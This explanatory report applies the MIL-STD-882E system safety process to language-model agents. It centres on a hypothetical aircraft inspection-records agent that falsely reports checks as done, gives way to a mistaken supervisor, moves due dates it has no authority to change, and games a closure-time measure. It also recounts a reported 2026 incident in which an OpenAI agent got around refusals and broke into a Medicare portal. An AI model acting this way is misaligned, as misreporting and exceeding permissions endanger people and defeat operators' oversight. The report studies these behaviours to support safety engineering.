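# MIL-STD-882E and the behavioral tendencies of language models

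## The system safety process and the behavior at issue

MIL-STD-882E is the United States Department of Defense's standard practice for system safety, the engineering discipline of finding ways a system could kill or injure people, destroy property or damage the environment, and removing them or making them less likely. Military program offices and their contractors apply it to aircraft, ships, munitions and the software that runs them. In each case, engineers list the hazards, rate how bad the resulting accidents would be and how likely they are, reduce the risk where they can, and ask an official with the right authority to accept the remaining risk.

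Engineers developed that process on hardware and conventional software. Language models are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text. They now also work as agents, carrying out tasks step by step with tools such as databases and email. Some agents behave in ways nobody specified. For example, an agent may report work it did not do, or exceed the scope its operators authorized. Whether the military's process can handle such a tendency the way it handles a leaking fuel line depends first on what the standard requires and how it defines its terms.

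### When the standard binds

Department of Defense Instruction 5000.88, on the engineering of defense systems, binds the Department's own program offices. It directs a program's lead systems engineer to apply the 882E method to risks from system-related hazards. DeLuca and Vega noted this requirement in *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* (2024), a briefing from the Pentagon's research and engineering office.

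The standard applies when a solicitation or contract cites it, and the contract's wording determines which parts are mandatory. Under revision E, the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2012), only Sections 3 and 4 are mandatory if the contract names no specific task. Section 3 contains the definitions, and Section 4 contains the eight-element process, the risk matrix and the provisions on software. The standard also has 25 numbered tasks in management, analysis, evaluation and verification, each of which binds the contractor only if the contract calls for it by number. A contract that cites 882E without naming any tasks therefore requires the risk matrix but not, for example, the functional hazard analysis of Task 208.

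The term "artificial intelligence" does not appear in the two mandatory sections of the 2012 text. The reference site AcqNotes lists artificial intelligence and autonomy among the sources of hazards that a program must assess under the process, but it gives no source for that requirement. A language model can still fall within the scope without being named. The Department of Defense defines software as computer instructions and computer data that enable a computer to perform computational or control functions, and it includes commercial off-the-shelf products. A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are computer data under this definition. The definition of a system is broader and includes personnel, data and services as well as machines.

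### History and current edition

Smith (2008), in *Update on Revisions to MIL-STD-882*, dates the first edition to July 1969 and describes it as the Department of Defense's first system safety standard. Revision A, *System Safety Program Requirements* (Department of Defense, 1977), replaced it on 28 June 1977. Later editions grew more prescriptive until revision D, in February 2000, which specified what programs had to achieve but not how. Walker (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, attributes this change to the acquisition reform of the time. Revision E, dated 11 May 2012, restored the task descriptions at the request of government and industry and added techniques for software.

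The edition in force is revision E with Change 1, of 27 September 2023. The Department made the change to carry out a plan for reducing civilian harm in military operations. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, reports that the change added to the foreword a commitment to mitigating civilian harm, defined civilian harm, and included civilian-harm requirements among the examples of requirements that a program must identify. It also put the opening paragraph of Section 4 into contractually binding language, reformatted the paragraph after it, and replaced references to a single instruction on risk acceptance with references to the whole 5000 series. Hales lists no change to the severity categories, the probability levels or the matrix, so their 2012 wording very probably still holds. The 2012 paragraph numbers are less certain, because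 DeLuca and Vega place the new definition at 3.2.4, which would push every later definition down by one.

Revision F does not seem to exist yet. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), still listed Change 1 as active and most current in June 2026, and its scope statement repeats the rule about Sections 3 and 4 word for word. A joint working group has been considering a successor since 2021. The group first looked for a non-government standard, because federal agencies must use one where practical. According to Hales, it identified 31 candidates, found one worth a full evaluation, and rejected it in December 2022, in part because it had no mandatory risk matrix. DeLuca and Vega reported in *MIL-STD-882E* (October 2024) that the group had listed 62 gaps in the current text, and that the Air Force would prepare a revision F only if the group recommended it and the Defense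 Standardization Council approved.

### Mishap, hazard, causal factor and risk

A mishap is an event or series of events that unintentionally causes death, injury or work-related illness, damages or destroys equipment or property, or harms the environment. A hazard is a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap. A causal factor is a mechanism that triggers the hazard. Risk is the combination of a mishap's severity and its probability.

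The Department of Defense's 1977 definition of a hazard included an example that revision E omits: fuel in an undesired location is a hazard, but the fuel itself is not. The example can be extended to the other terms. If a worn seal lets fuel drip into an engine bay, the worn seal is the causal factor, the fuel lying next to hot metal is the hazard, and any resulting fire is the mishap.

The 1977 edition defined probability as the likelihood that a hazard will occur, whereas revision E defines it as the likelihood that a mishap will occur. The change matters a great deal for anything that goes wrong often but seldom does harm. Suppose fuel drips into the bay ten times a year and one drip in ten thousand ignites. An engineer using the 1977 definition would rate the likelihood of a drip, while one using revision E would rate the likelihood of a fire, which is ten thousand times lower.

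### The eight elements

Section 4 lists the eight elements of the process in their typical order, though the Department of Defense expects programs to repeat earlier steps.

1. Document the system safety approach. The program manager and the contractor describe how they will manage risk as part of the engineering work, identify the requirements that the system must meet, and define how the responsible authority will accept risks. They also set up a hazard tracking system, a log that follows each hazard from its discovery to the formal acceptance of its risk. Both the government and the contractor can read it.

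2. Identify and document hazards. Engineers analyze hardware, software, the interfaces between them, the interfaces with people, and the intended use and environment. They draw on mishap data and on lessons from older and similar systems, and they consider the whole life of the system up to its disposal.

3. Assess and document risk. For each hazard, in every mode of the system, they give the possible mishap a severity category from 1 to 4 and a probability level from A to F. The two together form a risk assessment code, such as 1D.

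4. Identify and document risk mitigation measures. The aim is to eliminate the hazard. Where that is impossible, engineers look for ways to reduce the risk, in an order of preference that starts with changes to the design and ends with signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. They estimate how much each option would achieve.

5. Reduce risk. The program selects measures by cost, feasibility and effectiveness, puts them in place, and reports progress at technical reviews.

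6. Verify, validate and document risk reduction. Engineers check that each measure is in place, and also that it works, by analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection.

7. Accept risk and document. An authority that Department policy designates must accept the remaining risk before anyone exposes people, equipment or the environment to the hazard. For Serious and High risks, a representative of the users must formally concur first.

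8. Manage life-cycle risk. Once the system is in service, the program office keeps the log current and watches for changes in hardware, software, users, interfaces and missions. A new hazard, or a known one that proves riskier than the earlier assessment, needs a fresh acceptance.

The log can list several risk ratings for one hazard at once. The initial risk is the first assessment and stays fixed as a baseline. The target risk is the level the program manager plans to reach. An event risk applies to one hardware and software configuration during one event, such as a flight test.

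### The risk matrix

The third element ends in a lookup. The engineer takes the severity category of the mishap and its probability level and reads the risk level from this matrix:

| Severity | Frequent (A) | Probable (B) | Occasional (C) | Remote (D) | Improbable (E) | Eliminated (F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (1) | High | High | High | Serious | Medium | Eliminated |
| Critical (2) | High | High | Serious | Medium | Medium | Eliminated |
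| Marginal (3) | Serious | Serious | Medium | Medium | Medium | Eliminated |
| Negligible (4) | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Eliminated |

A program may use a different matrix only with formal approval, and must derive it from the standard's tables. The effect of likelihood on the risk level depends on the severity of the mishap. For a Catastrophic mishap, moving from Occasional to Remote lowers the risk from High to Serious, and moving to Improbable lowers it to Medium, so an engineer who is unsure of the likelihood is also unsure of the risk level. For a Marginal mishap, all three likelihoods give Medium, so the same uncertainty doesn't affect the result. The risk of a Catastrophic mishap can't fall below Medium unless the program eliminates the hazard, and the Department of Defense doesn't allow a program to reach level F (Eliminated) through training, warnings or protective equipment.

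### Tendencies and how to test for them

A disposition is a model's tendency to behave in a certain way across a class of situations. The term does not imply intention or deceit. Philosophers use it for properties such as fragility. A glass is fragile because it would break if dropped, even if nobody ever drops it. Similarly, an agent can have a tendency to report unfinished work as finished even during a month in which all the work it handles is complete. The class of situations is part of the description, so "overstates completion when evidence is missing and a deadline is close" is a different tendency from "overstates completion" and needs a different test.

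Such a tendency can arise without anyone specifying it. Developers train a model by adjusting its weights, often many billions of them, so that its outputs score better on some measure. If the measure rewards convincing reports of finished work whether or not the work is finished, training can strengthen the tendency to report completion falsely as well as the tendency to finish the work.

A performance test measures what a model can do. An examiner sets tasks with known answers and counts how many the model gets right. A propensity evaluation measures what the model tends to do when it could act in several ways. The examiner counts how often it acts in each way.

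An agent can score well on a performance test and still behave badly on the job. For example, if an agent that processes inspection records is tested on 1,000 records in which mechanics documented every check, it can score 100 percent by marking everything as done without reading the records. A better performance test would include records with gaps and have the agent judge whether there is evidence for a given check. A correct answer shows that the agent can detect a gap when asked, but not what it does when its job is to close the record and nobody asks. To find out, the examiner has to assign the ordinary job, plant a gap in the record, leave the agent free to stop, query the mechanic or close the record anyway, and repeat this often enough to estimate how often it does each.

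A tendency of this kind counts as a systematic failure, which engineers define as one that follows from the design and recurs whenever its conditions recur. Random failures, by contrast, happen when parts wear out, and a mechanic can repair a machine with a worn bearing by fitting a new one. An agent that closes a record wrongly is in the same condition as when it closes one correctly, and replacing it with another copy of the same model changes nothing because every copy has the same weights.

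Ordinary software bugs also recur under the same conditions, but a programmer can usually trace a bug to particular lines of code. A reviewer can read those lines, and a corrected version can go through the same tests as the old one. No line in a model corresponds to "mark the check as done". The behavior comes from the weights jointly, and retraining to suppress it may change other behavior as well. Most language models also choose each piece of text by drawing from a probability distribution, so an agent may handle the same record correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday. The same conditions therefore produce the behavior with a certain probability, which engineers can estimate by counting how often it occurs. MIL-STD-882E does not expect such an estimate for conventional software. Section 4 calls the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best" to determine,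 and uses the software's degree of control instead.

### The inspection-records agent

A hypothetical system makes the problem concrete. All of its figures are illustrative.

An operator of 500 aircraft uses an agent built on a language model to close inspection records. After each inspection, the mechanics upload their notes, measurements and photographs. The agent compares these with the list of required checks, marks each check as done or not done, and closes the record when every check is done. The agent does not control any aircraft, but the people who release aircraft for flight treat a closed record as evidence that the inspection took place.

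The agent reads the records well in performance tests, but in service it sometimes marks a check as done when it was not and closes the record. This report calls that a false closure. A typical case might be a long list with evidence for every check except the last, which the mechanic did not reach before the shift ended. The software runs as its developers built it, and its logs contain no error message.

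Each aircraft has 200 closures a year and stays in service for 20 years, for a total of 4,000 closures. The whole fleet has 100,000 closures a year and 2 million over its life. The exposure, meaning the denominator of a probability, could be one closure, one aircraft's life or the fleet's life, and the choice changes the probability considerably. MIL-STD-882E describes each probability level twice, once for an individual item and once for a fleet or inventory. Improbable generally means less than one in a million, but Section 4 does not specify which exposure that figure uses.

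Suppose an event has a one in a million chance of occurring at each closure, independently of other closures. The expected number of events is 0.004 over the life of one aircraft and 2 over the life of the fleet, so the chance of at least one is about 0.4 percent for the aircraft and about 86 percent for the fleet. Section 4 requires the program to document any numerical definitions of probability it uses, but for this agent the record is of little use unless it also includes the exposure they apply to. Only mishaps count toward the total, so a false closure that a mechanic catches before the next flight is excluded.

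## Whether a behavioral tendency counts as a hazard

The operator's safety engineers know that the inspection-records agent sometimes closes a record with a check missing. They have to enter this tendency in the hazard tracking system, which has separate fields for the hazard, its causal factors and the possible mishap. The field they choose affects what they rate, what they try to fix and when they can call the problem solved.

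### Hazard, causal factor or neither

The case for entering the tendency as the hazard is that the definition includes a "potential condition", which does not require any part to fail. The tendency is in the model's weights from the day the operator installs the agent, and it could lead to a crash if a false closure lets an aircraft fly with an undetected crack. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), a paper for the security company Trail of Bits, uses "hazard" this way. Its sample hazard is a language model that generates biased text, disproportionately harming or benefiting some groups.

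The definition's phrase "could lead to" sets no limit on the number of steps between a hazard and a mishap. By the same reasoning, a mechanic's habit of rushing at the end of a shift is a hazard, and so is the shift pattern that makes him rush. Location also matters, as it does for the fuel in the 1977 edition's example. A tendency to overstate how much work is complete hurts nobody in an agent that keeps a canteen's stock list, but it matters in the inspection agent because the people who release aircraft rely on that agent's reports. If an entry lists only the tendency and not where the agent is used, engineers can't give it a sensible severity category, because the same tendency could cause a crash or a shortage in a canteen.

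The engineers could instead enter the tendency as a causal factor. The hazard would then be a condition of the aircraft and its paperwork: the aircraft is available for flight without a required check, and the release staff don't know. The tendency would be a mechanism that brings this condition about. The Department of Defense treats software similarly in Appendix B, which is guidance rather than a requirement. The standard's list of log fields also gives software as an example of a causal factor.

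The engineers can enter the tendency and a missing check together as the causal factor, because the definition allows for several mechanisms. The tendency alone arguably doesn't trigger the hazard, since the agent closes thousands of records correctly while it has the tendency. The engineers should enter the combination in any case, because "marks the last check as done when every other check has evidence" is much easier to test than "overstates completion".

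A false closure in the inspection records can be both a quality defect and a cause of a hazard, even though the agent handles paperwork and a person makes every release decision. The Department's definition of a system includes data and personnel, and Appendix B calls for thorough analysis of software that contributes to mishaps even indirectly, for example by processing safety-significant data. For the canteen, a false closure is only a defect for the quality staff to fix, so the tendency belongs in neither field.

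The log would look quite different in each case:

| Log field | Tendency as hazard | Tendency as causal factor | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The agent tends to mark checks as done without evidence | An aircraft is available for flight with a required check not done, and the release staff don't know | No entry |
| Causal factor | Training that rewarded convincing reports | The agent tends to mark a missing check as done when the rest of the list has evidence | No entry |
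| Mishap | Any harm that a false report could cause | A part that the check would have caught fails in flight | No entry |
| Effect of a new model version | The whole entry needs a new assessment | The hazard stands, and engineers re-examine this cause | None |
| What would resolve it | A model shown to lack the tendency | A release process that a false closure can't affect, which removes this cause but not others | The quality staff close a defect report |

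The last row has the largest practical effect. No finite number of tests can show that a trained model is incapable of a behavior, so a tendency recorded as a hazard would probably never reach the level "Eliminated" while the model stayed in use. If the tendency is recorded as a causal factor, the operator can keep it from contributing to a crash without retraining the model, for instance by having release staff use the mechanics' signed lists and ignore the agent's closures. The hazard would remain open, with one fewer cause, because a mechanic could still sign falsely.

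Entering the tendency as a causal factor therefore fits the definitions better and gives the engineers something they can rate. However, a tendency with many effects then has no entry of its own in the log and appears only as one cause among several under each of many hazards.

### The word "unintentional"

Under MIL-STD-882E, the harm in a mishap has to be unintentional. Many models write out intermediate reasoning as they work, and an investigator might find that the model acknowledged there that a check was missing before it went ahead with the closure. This would raise the question of whether the closure was deliberate and the crash therefore not a mishap.

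In the definition of a mishap, "unintentional" describes the harm, not the act that led to it. A mechanic who signs for a check he skipped does so on purpose, but he doesn't intend anyone to die, so a resulting crash is a mishap. The same reasoning applies to the agent, and engineers can use it without deciding whether a model can intend anything. The definition of a hazard also refers to an "unplanned" event. Rodriguez (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E: Mandatory Definitions*, explains that the drafters added the word to emphasize that mishaps typically aren't planned. They made an exception for negative environmental impacts from planned events so that environmental specialists could use the same method.

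Cases are harder to classify when the damage is part of the agent's plan. Suppose an agent told to clear storage errors deletes the only copy of a maintenance database because doing so stops the errors. The standard's definition of a mishap covers unintentional losses but doesn't specify whose intention counts. If the agent's intention counted, some of the worst behavior would fall outside the safety process. The operators' intention is the better test. The word "unintentional" separates accidents from the destruction that a weapon's users want, and software is part of the system under the Department's definitions, not one of its users.

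An outsider might trick the agent into deleting the database. Khlaaf assigns such attacks to security, which protects a system from its environment, whereas safety protects the environment from the system. She accepts that engineers can also treat a threat as a type of hazard, so the database entry could stay in the log with an attacker listed as another cause.

### Listing the hazards of a model

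One of the standard's two optional tasks that produce hazard entries is the preliminary hazard list (Task 201), which comes early in development, possibly before the program has chosen a model. The contractor examines the concept and reviews documents on similar and older systems, including incident reports, hazard logs, safety analyses and test results. Each entry needs at least a brief description of the hazard and its causal factors.

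For the inspection agent, the older system is the clerks who closed records by hand. Their error reports would show what happens when release staff rely on a wrong record. Similar systems include other agents, such as those in the 2026 incidents, and the test results include whatever the model's developer has published. These sources suggest what to put on the list, but they are weak evidence of how often each item will occur, because another model, or the next version of the same one, may behave differently.

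A grid is a practical way to combine the two kinds of knowledge. The engineers list the agent's functions along one side and the known tendencies along the other, and ask in each cell what could happen to an aircraft. For example, five functions (reading uploads, matching evidence to checks, marking checks, querying mechanics and closing records) and four tendencies give 20 cells, many of which will stay empty. In the cell for querying mechanics and agreement with superiors, the engineers might describe an agent that stops asking about a missing check because a supervisor wrote that the mechanic was busy.

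The functional hazard analysis (Task 208) starts from functions alone. The contractor breaks the system into its major components, describes what each one does, and works out the consequences if a function is lost, degraded, wrong, or performed at the wrong time or out of order. If the agent can't close records, aircraft wait on the ground, which costs money but injures nobody. If it closes a record too early, it may miss a mechanic's late upload about a crack. If it closes a record wrongly, that is a false closure, and the engineers can find this hazard without knowing the model's tendencies because they only have to ask what a wrong closure would do.

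The method works less well for behavior that isn't part of any intended function. Suppose the agent's database account also allows it to change inspection due dates. Nobody intended the agent to do this, so "change due dates" isn't on the list of functions, and nobody considers what a wrong change would do. The remedy is to list every action the agent's tools permit, not just the intended ones.

Task 208 also has the contractor map each software function to the lowest level of the design, such as a module. In conventional software, marking, querying and closing might be separate modules with separate bugs. In the agent, the same weights produce all three, so one tendency can affect them together. An agent that treats a missing check as done has no reason to query the mechanic about it, so engineers who count the query as a safeguard against a wrong mark overestimate the system's protection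 against that error.

### Four hazard statements

A hazard statement combines a source, a mechanism and an outcome. Here the source is what can cause the damage, the mechanism includes the tendency and the conditions in which it appears, and the outcome is the mishap. All four statements are illustrative and concern the inspection agent.

| Tendency | Source | Mechanism | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
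| False reports of completion | A fatigue crack in a wing fitting, which the last check on the list would have found | Every other check has evidence, so the agent marks the last one as done and closes the record; release staff clear the aircraft | The fitting fails in flight and the crew die |
| Agreement with a mistaken superior | A brake worn past its limit | The agent reports a missing brake check; a supervisor, thinking of another aircraft, insists that the mechanic did it; the agent gives way without new evidence and closes the record | The brake fails on landing and the aircraft leaves the runway, injuring the crew |
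| Action beyond authorized scope | A hydraulic hose past its replacement date | The agent can't close a record with an overdue hose check, so it uses its database access to move the due date, which it has no authority to do | The hose bursts, the fluid ignites and fire destroys the aircraft |
| Gaming of a success measure | A corroded landing-gear strut | The operator scores the agent on records closed within 24 hours; the agent moves the unfinished strut check to a new record and closes the old one on time | The gear collapses on landing and damages the aircraft |

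The statements describe what the agent does and when, which a tester can reproduce, and they leave out motive. They also need different tests. A test of the first needs a gap in the evidence, and a test of the second needs a confident person who is wrong. In the last one, the agent writes nothing false, since the new record correctly lists the strut check as outstanding, so a reviewer who searched the records for false statements would miss the behavior.

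Still, the four share one hazard: the aircraft is available for flight with a check not done, and the people releasing it don't know. The engineers could log that hazard once, with four causal factors and four possible mishaps. A single entry makes it easier to see that one safeguard might interrupt all four sequences. Release staff could compare the original list of checks with the mechanics' signatures, if the operator keeps both where the agent can't change them.

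### Alignment as a requirement, safety as the absence of harm

The safeguard at the release desk protects the aircraft whether or not the agent behaves as its operators wish. AI developers, however, often use "safety" to mean alignment, the effort to make a system's goals and behavior match human values. Khlaaf's main argument, which she published in March 2023 and posted as a preprint in 2026, is that this usage confuses two long-established engineering concepts, system requirements and safety. A system requirement states what a system must do to satisfy its stakeholders' needs or intent. Those needs are human values, so alignment is a kind of system requirement. Safety means preventing the system from harming people, property or the environment, and a system can do harm while meeting every requirement its designers wrote.

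Her example is a self-driving car. One system requirement is that the car move into the correct lane before a turn. A car that always does so could still cut in front of other traffic. The safety requirement is that the car not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user traveling at a legal speed to brake, accelerate or corner at more than two meters per second squared. Engineers find that limit by analyzing what could go wrong when the car does its job. Developers who treat meeting the intent as proof of safety skip this analysis, and in her view they give up responsibility for safety.

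The inspection agent shows why she has a point. Suppose its developers remove all four tendencies, and it closes a record only when there is evidence for each check. A mechanic then uploads last month's photograph of the wing fitting by mistake. The photograph is clear and shows the right part number, and the agent's instructions don't mention dates, so it closes the record. The agent has done what its operators asked, but the aircraft flies with a cracked fitting. Good behavior by the model is therefore not enough for safety. It is also not necessary in every use, since the canteen agent that overstates its stock violates its operators' intent but endangers nobody.

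Tendencies still fall within safety, because Khlaaf also counts harm from failed attempts to meet the intent as a safety matter, and a false closure is one such attempt. Her argument implies that engineers should assess a tendency by the harm it can do in a particular use. She recommends a separate risk assessment for each intended application of a general-purpose model and names MIL-STD-882E as a suitable basis.

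Assessing each use separately can miss a tendency that recurs across uses. Suppose 40 programs use the same model for different kinds of record-keeping. Each runs 5,000 tasks a year, and the model falsely reports completion once in 20,000 tasks. Each program can expect one false report every four years and has a 78 percent chance of seeing none in any given year, while the 40 programs together have about ten a year. Every program could competently assess its own use and conclude that the problem is rare or absent, and nobody would have the evidence that it is common.

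Separate assessments can also contain the same error. If the operator adds a second agent to audit the closures and it runs on the same model as the first, it may accept the missing check for the same reason the first agent marked it as done. Task 209, the hazard analysis for systems of systems, could catch this because it looks for hazards that exist only when systems work together. But it covers only systems that depend on each other to provide a capability, which excludes forty unrelated programs that bought the same model.

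The standard's treatment of hazardous materials is a precedent for tracking a source of harm across different uses. The Department of Defense defines a hazardous material as an item or substance that could cause harm because of its chemical, physical, toxicological or biological properties. Under Task 108, the government and the contractor agree on a list of such materials and class each as prohibited, restricted or tracked. The contractor must obtain approval before using a prohibited material and must try to eliminate or minimize a restricted one. The contractor also reports the location and quantity of every listed material in the system, even if nobody has linked it to a particular accident.

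As written, Task 108 doesn't cover behavioral tendencies, because they aren't chemical or physical properties. But a program could keep a similar register, with an entry for each tendency of each model version and a list of the places where the system uses that model. It would still need the hazard log, just as engineers still have to work out what a toxic solvent could do in a particular cabin. The reply therefore shows that assessment by use needs a second record, organized by model, and someone above the level of a single program to compare the entries, but it doesn't refute Khlaaf.

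### Completeness and the operational design domain

It is hard to list all the hazards of a general-purpose model, even for a single use. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) analyzed a simple application that recommends hiking trails, using a modified form of STPA, which examines how a system is controlled. With help from a language model, they listed 20 stakeholder groups, 145 losses those groups could suffer and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50.

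Many of those 50 would not count under MIL-STD-882E. A lack of personalized recommendations injures nobody, and the absence of a monitoring dashboard is more a missing safeguard than a dangerous condition. Others clearly would count, such as recommending a trail during hazardous conditions. The researchers report that they would not have anticipated many of the entries without a systematic method. The length of the list doesn't necessarily make it complete, because the count depends on how finely the analysts divide the hazards, and a language model that helps write the list may overlook the same things as the model under analysis.

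Khlaaf proposes narrowing the question with an operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which a system is supposed to work properly. The term comes from automated driving, where a car may be safe on a highway in clear weather but unsafe on city streets or in snow. Khlaaf extends it to AI systems with five categories: the application, the users and other people involved, the vector (the part of the system through which harm could arise), protected characteristics such as disability or language, and assets. Assessors specify the application, go through the categories and their combinations, and record the hazards they find, with a field for each category. Their measures against those hazards become safety requirements, and they then repeat the assessment.

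For the inspection agent, the application would be maintenance records for one type of aircraft. The people would include mechanics, release staff and any supervisor who can message the agent. The vectors would include the uploads and the database account. Protected characteristics are relevant because they include language, and an agent might misread notes by mechanics who write in their second language. An engineer thinking only about aircraft parts could easily miss that. Listing the supervisor and the database account also gives the assessors a reason to consider deference and unauthorized changes.

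The envelope limits the number of situations to assess, but many remain. Even with the application fixed, the main entries in Khlaaf's other four categories give more than 6,000 combinations. Most have no bearing on inspection records, but assessors have to judge which ones do. A description of the surroundings also doesn't necessarily reveal a tendency. For example, false closures happen when the last check on a long list is missing at the end of a shift, which is an ordinary situation well inside the envelope.

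Keeping the agent inside its envelope is a separate problem. A self-driving car can detect heavy rain and hand over to a driver. A language model's boundaries often depend on what a request means, which is harder to detect, and an agent that exceeds its authorized scope crosses them by its own actions. Giving the agent a database account without permission to change due dates prevents it from changing them, which a written rule alone doesn't do. People can also change how the agent is used. If supervisors start asking the inspection agent whether a repair can wait until next month, they have added a use that nobody assessed, and the hazard list is out of date even though the model and its software haven't changed.

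## Rating severity

The operator's engineers have now logged a hazard: an aircraft is available for flight although a required check hasn't been done, and the release staff don't know. Next they choose a severity category based on how bad the resulting mishap could be, without yet considering how likely it is.

### The four categories

The Department of Defense sorts consequences by harm to people, harm to the environment and cost:

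| Severity category | People | Environment | Monetary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (1) | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible significant impact | $10 million or more |
| Critical (2) | Permanent partial disability, or injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | Reversible significant impact | $1 million to under $10 million |
| Marginal (3) | Injury or illness that costs at least one work day | Reversible moderate impact | $100,000 to under $1 million |
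| Negligible (4) | Injury or illness that costs no work day | Minimal impact | Under $100,000 |

A mishap has to meet only one criterion to enter a category, and its worst consequence determines which category it gets. Suppose the worn brake from the hazard statements sends an aircraft off the runway. Both pilots spend a week in hospital and recover fully, and the repair costs $2.5 million. The injuries alone would be Marginal, because Critical requires a permanent disability or three people in hospital, but the repair bill makes the mishap Critical. If a burst hose starts a fire that destroys an empty $40 million aircraft, the mishap is Catastrophic even though nobody is injured. A landing gear collapse that costs $600,000 to repair is Marginal.

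One hazard can therefore lead to mishaps in three different categories, and the engineers should rate the likelihood of each mishap separately. If they combined the severity of the fire with the likelihood of the gear collapse, the resulting code would describe neither mishap.

Monetary loss is the sum of the estimated costs of repairing or replacing equipment and facilities, cleaning up the environment, covering injuries and meeting environmental liabilities, and any known fines or penalties. The thresholds are fixed dollar amounts, which Revision E raised in 2012. A repair that cost $9 million then may well cost more than $10 million today, which would move it from Critical to Catastrophic. Catastrophic is the highest category, so the death of one mechanic gets the same rating as the loss of a transport aircraft with 200 people aboard.

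### Severity depends on the use

The severity of a tendency to report unfinished work as finished depends on the mishap it can cause. In the inspection agent, it can hide a crack in a wing fitting and kill a crew, so the mishap is Catastrophic. If an office uses the same model to process travel vouchers, the agent might report that it compared a hotel bill with the claim when it didn't, and the office might overpay a traveler by $200. That loss is Negligible at most, and it may not be a mishap at all, since the definition of monetary loss doesn't mention overpayments. If the engineers do count overpayments, they also have to decide which ones to add together. A mishap can be a series of events, and 3,000 such vouchers would cost $600,000, which is Marginal.

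Severity also varies within a single use. The inspection agent closes records for both wing fittings and cabin reading lights. A false closure on a reading light might cause only a bruised shin. If the engineers rate every false closure as Catastrophic because some could kill, they can no longer tell from the ratings which checks need protection most. They would do better to split the entry according to which part went unchecked.

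The appearance of a behavior is a poor guide to its severity. An agent that invents a detailed account of a phone call to a hotel has arguably behaved worse than one that checks off an item too early at the end of a long list, but the second error may bring down an aircraft. Retraining the model can make this error rarer, but it doesn't make the crash any less deadly. To lower the severity, the operator has to change how the agent is used, for example by letting it close only the records for cabin fittings.

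### Harms with no place in the table

The consequences in the table are all physical or financial, but much of the harm a text-producing agent could do to a military organization is neither, at least at first.

Mission failure is the clearest example of a harm that the severity categories don't cover. An agent that orders spare parts might report an order as placed when it wasn't, leaving 40 aircraft on the ground for three days during an operation. Nobody is ill or injured, and no aircraft is damaged. A commander might still consider this far worse than a $1 million repair, which is rated Critical.

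A distorted intelligence assessment is harder to rate because its severity depends on what readers do with it. Suppose an agent summarizes field reports and leaves out the doubts about one source. If the summary contributes to a strike on the wrong building, the deaths would be rated Catastrophic. If it leads a diplomat to negotiate from a false premise, there may be no injury or damage to rate. The engineers evaluate the agent before anyone has read the summary, so they would have to either rate almost any assessment that might inform a strike as Catastrophic or give no rating to assessments that could do great political damage.

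The table also handles escalation poorly. An agent that watches radar reports might label an exercise as an attack and trigger an alert, and the other side might respond with an alert of its own. If both sides only raise their alert levels, no criterion in the table covers what has happened. If they start shooting, the deaths result from deliberate decisions by commanders. The engineers can still call the deaths a mishap because the agent's operators didn't intend them, but the table would then put a war in the same category as a single fatal fall from a ladder.

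Disclosing data can also do serious harm without damaging any property. The inspection agent might email a question about a missing check to an outside address and attach the list of grounded aircraft. An adversary would learn which aircraft can't fly. The operator would still have its list, and an assessor using the table could count only the cost of any resulting repairs or fines as a loss.

### The Medicare portal

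A disclosed incident shows how little the table captures. In June 2026, an agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which reconstructs the incident from documents tabled in parliament, dates the intrusion to early on 19 June, Australian time. The agent had been assigned to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and then turned to the Medicare portal.

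OpenAI later told the agency that runs the portal, by email, that the agent had no account or password but got the server to run commands submitted through the portal's public interface. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patient records or credentials, deleted anything or kept its access. The defense minister, Richard Marles, said in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) that the portal held only aggregated figures on health care use.

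The intrusion ranks very low when judged by what happened. It injured nobody and didn't harm the environment. The agent copied data that the government still has, so it's doubtful that any property was lost or damaged, and without loss or damage there is no mishap. If the engineers count repairing the server as a monetary loss, a bill below $100,000 makes the case Negligible and a larger one could make it Marginal. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the situation "obviously unacceptable", while Marles described the impact as "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Engineers can record only Marles's judgment in the table, because Albanese was objecting to an agent that met refusals and went around them, and the severity of a mishap doesn't include how it came about.

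Fines could change the rating even if the agent did the same things and read the same files. If a future law attached a $10 million fine to such an intrusion, the monetary criterion would make it Catastrophic. *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* describes plans for a regulator that could impose significant penalties. It also reports that the federal police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The article is a news story reposted by HeadTopics, so it is weaker evidence than the tabled documents.

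The table also covers what "could result", which is more useful to a program assessing an agent in advance. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that OpenAI detected the intrusion on 11 August and notified the agency on 10 September. If the agent had altered the statistics, researchers might have used false figures for nearly three months. If the server had held patients' records, the disclosure could have resembled the 2024 theft from MediSecure, an Australian prescription service. According to Cyprus Mail, that theft exposed the personal and health information of about 12.9 million people and forced the company into administration. Even for a theft like that, the table covers certain costs but not the loss of privacy. If the server had controlled drug doses in a hospital, a test file in the wrong directory might have killed someone.

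This case complicates the rule that severity depends on the use. The agent's assigned use, research on spending, sounds harmless, but the agent could reach the open internet and tended to exceed its permissions. For that tendency, the engineers should base severity on both the agent's job and the systems it can reach. The intrusion also happened during OpenAI's training and evaluation runs, not in a product that customers were using. The Department of Defense requires a severity rating across all system modes, including testing, so a program that rated its agent only for operational use would leave out the conditions of this intrusion.

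### A severity table for code-writing models

The closest precedent for adapting the standard to a language model is *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022). The paper describes how OpenAI assessed Codex, a model it had trained further on public code to write programs from instructions. OpenAI assessed it as a service that outside users could send requests to.

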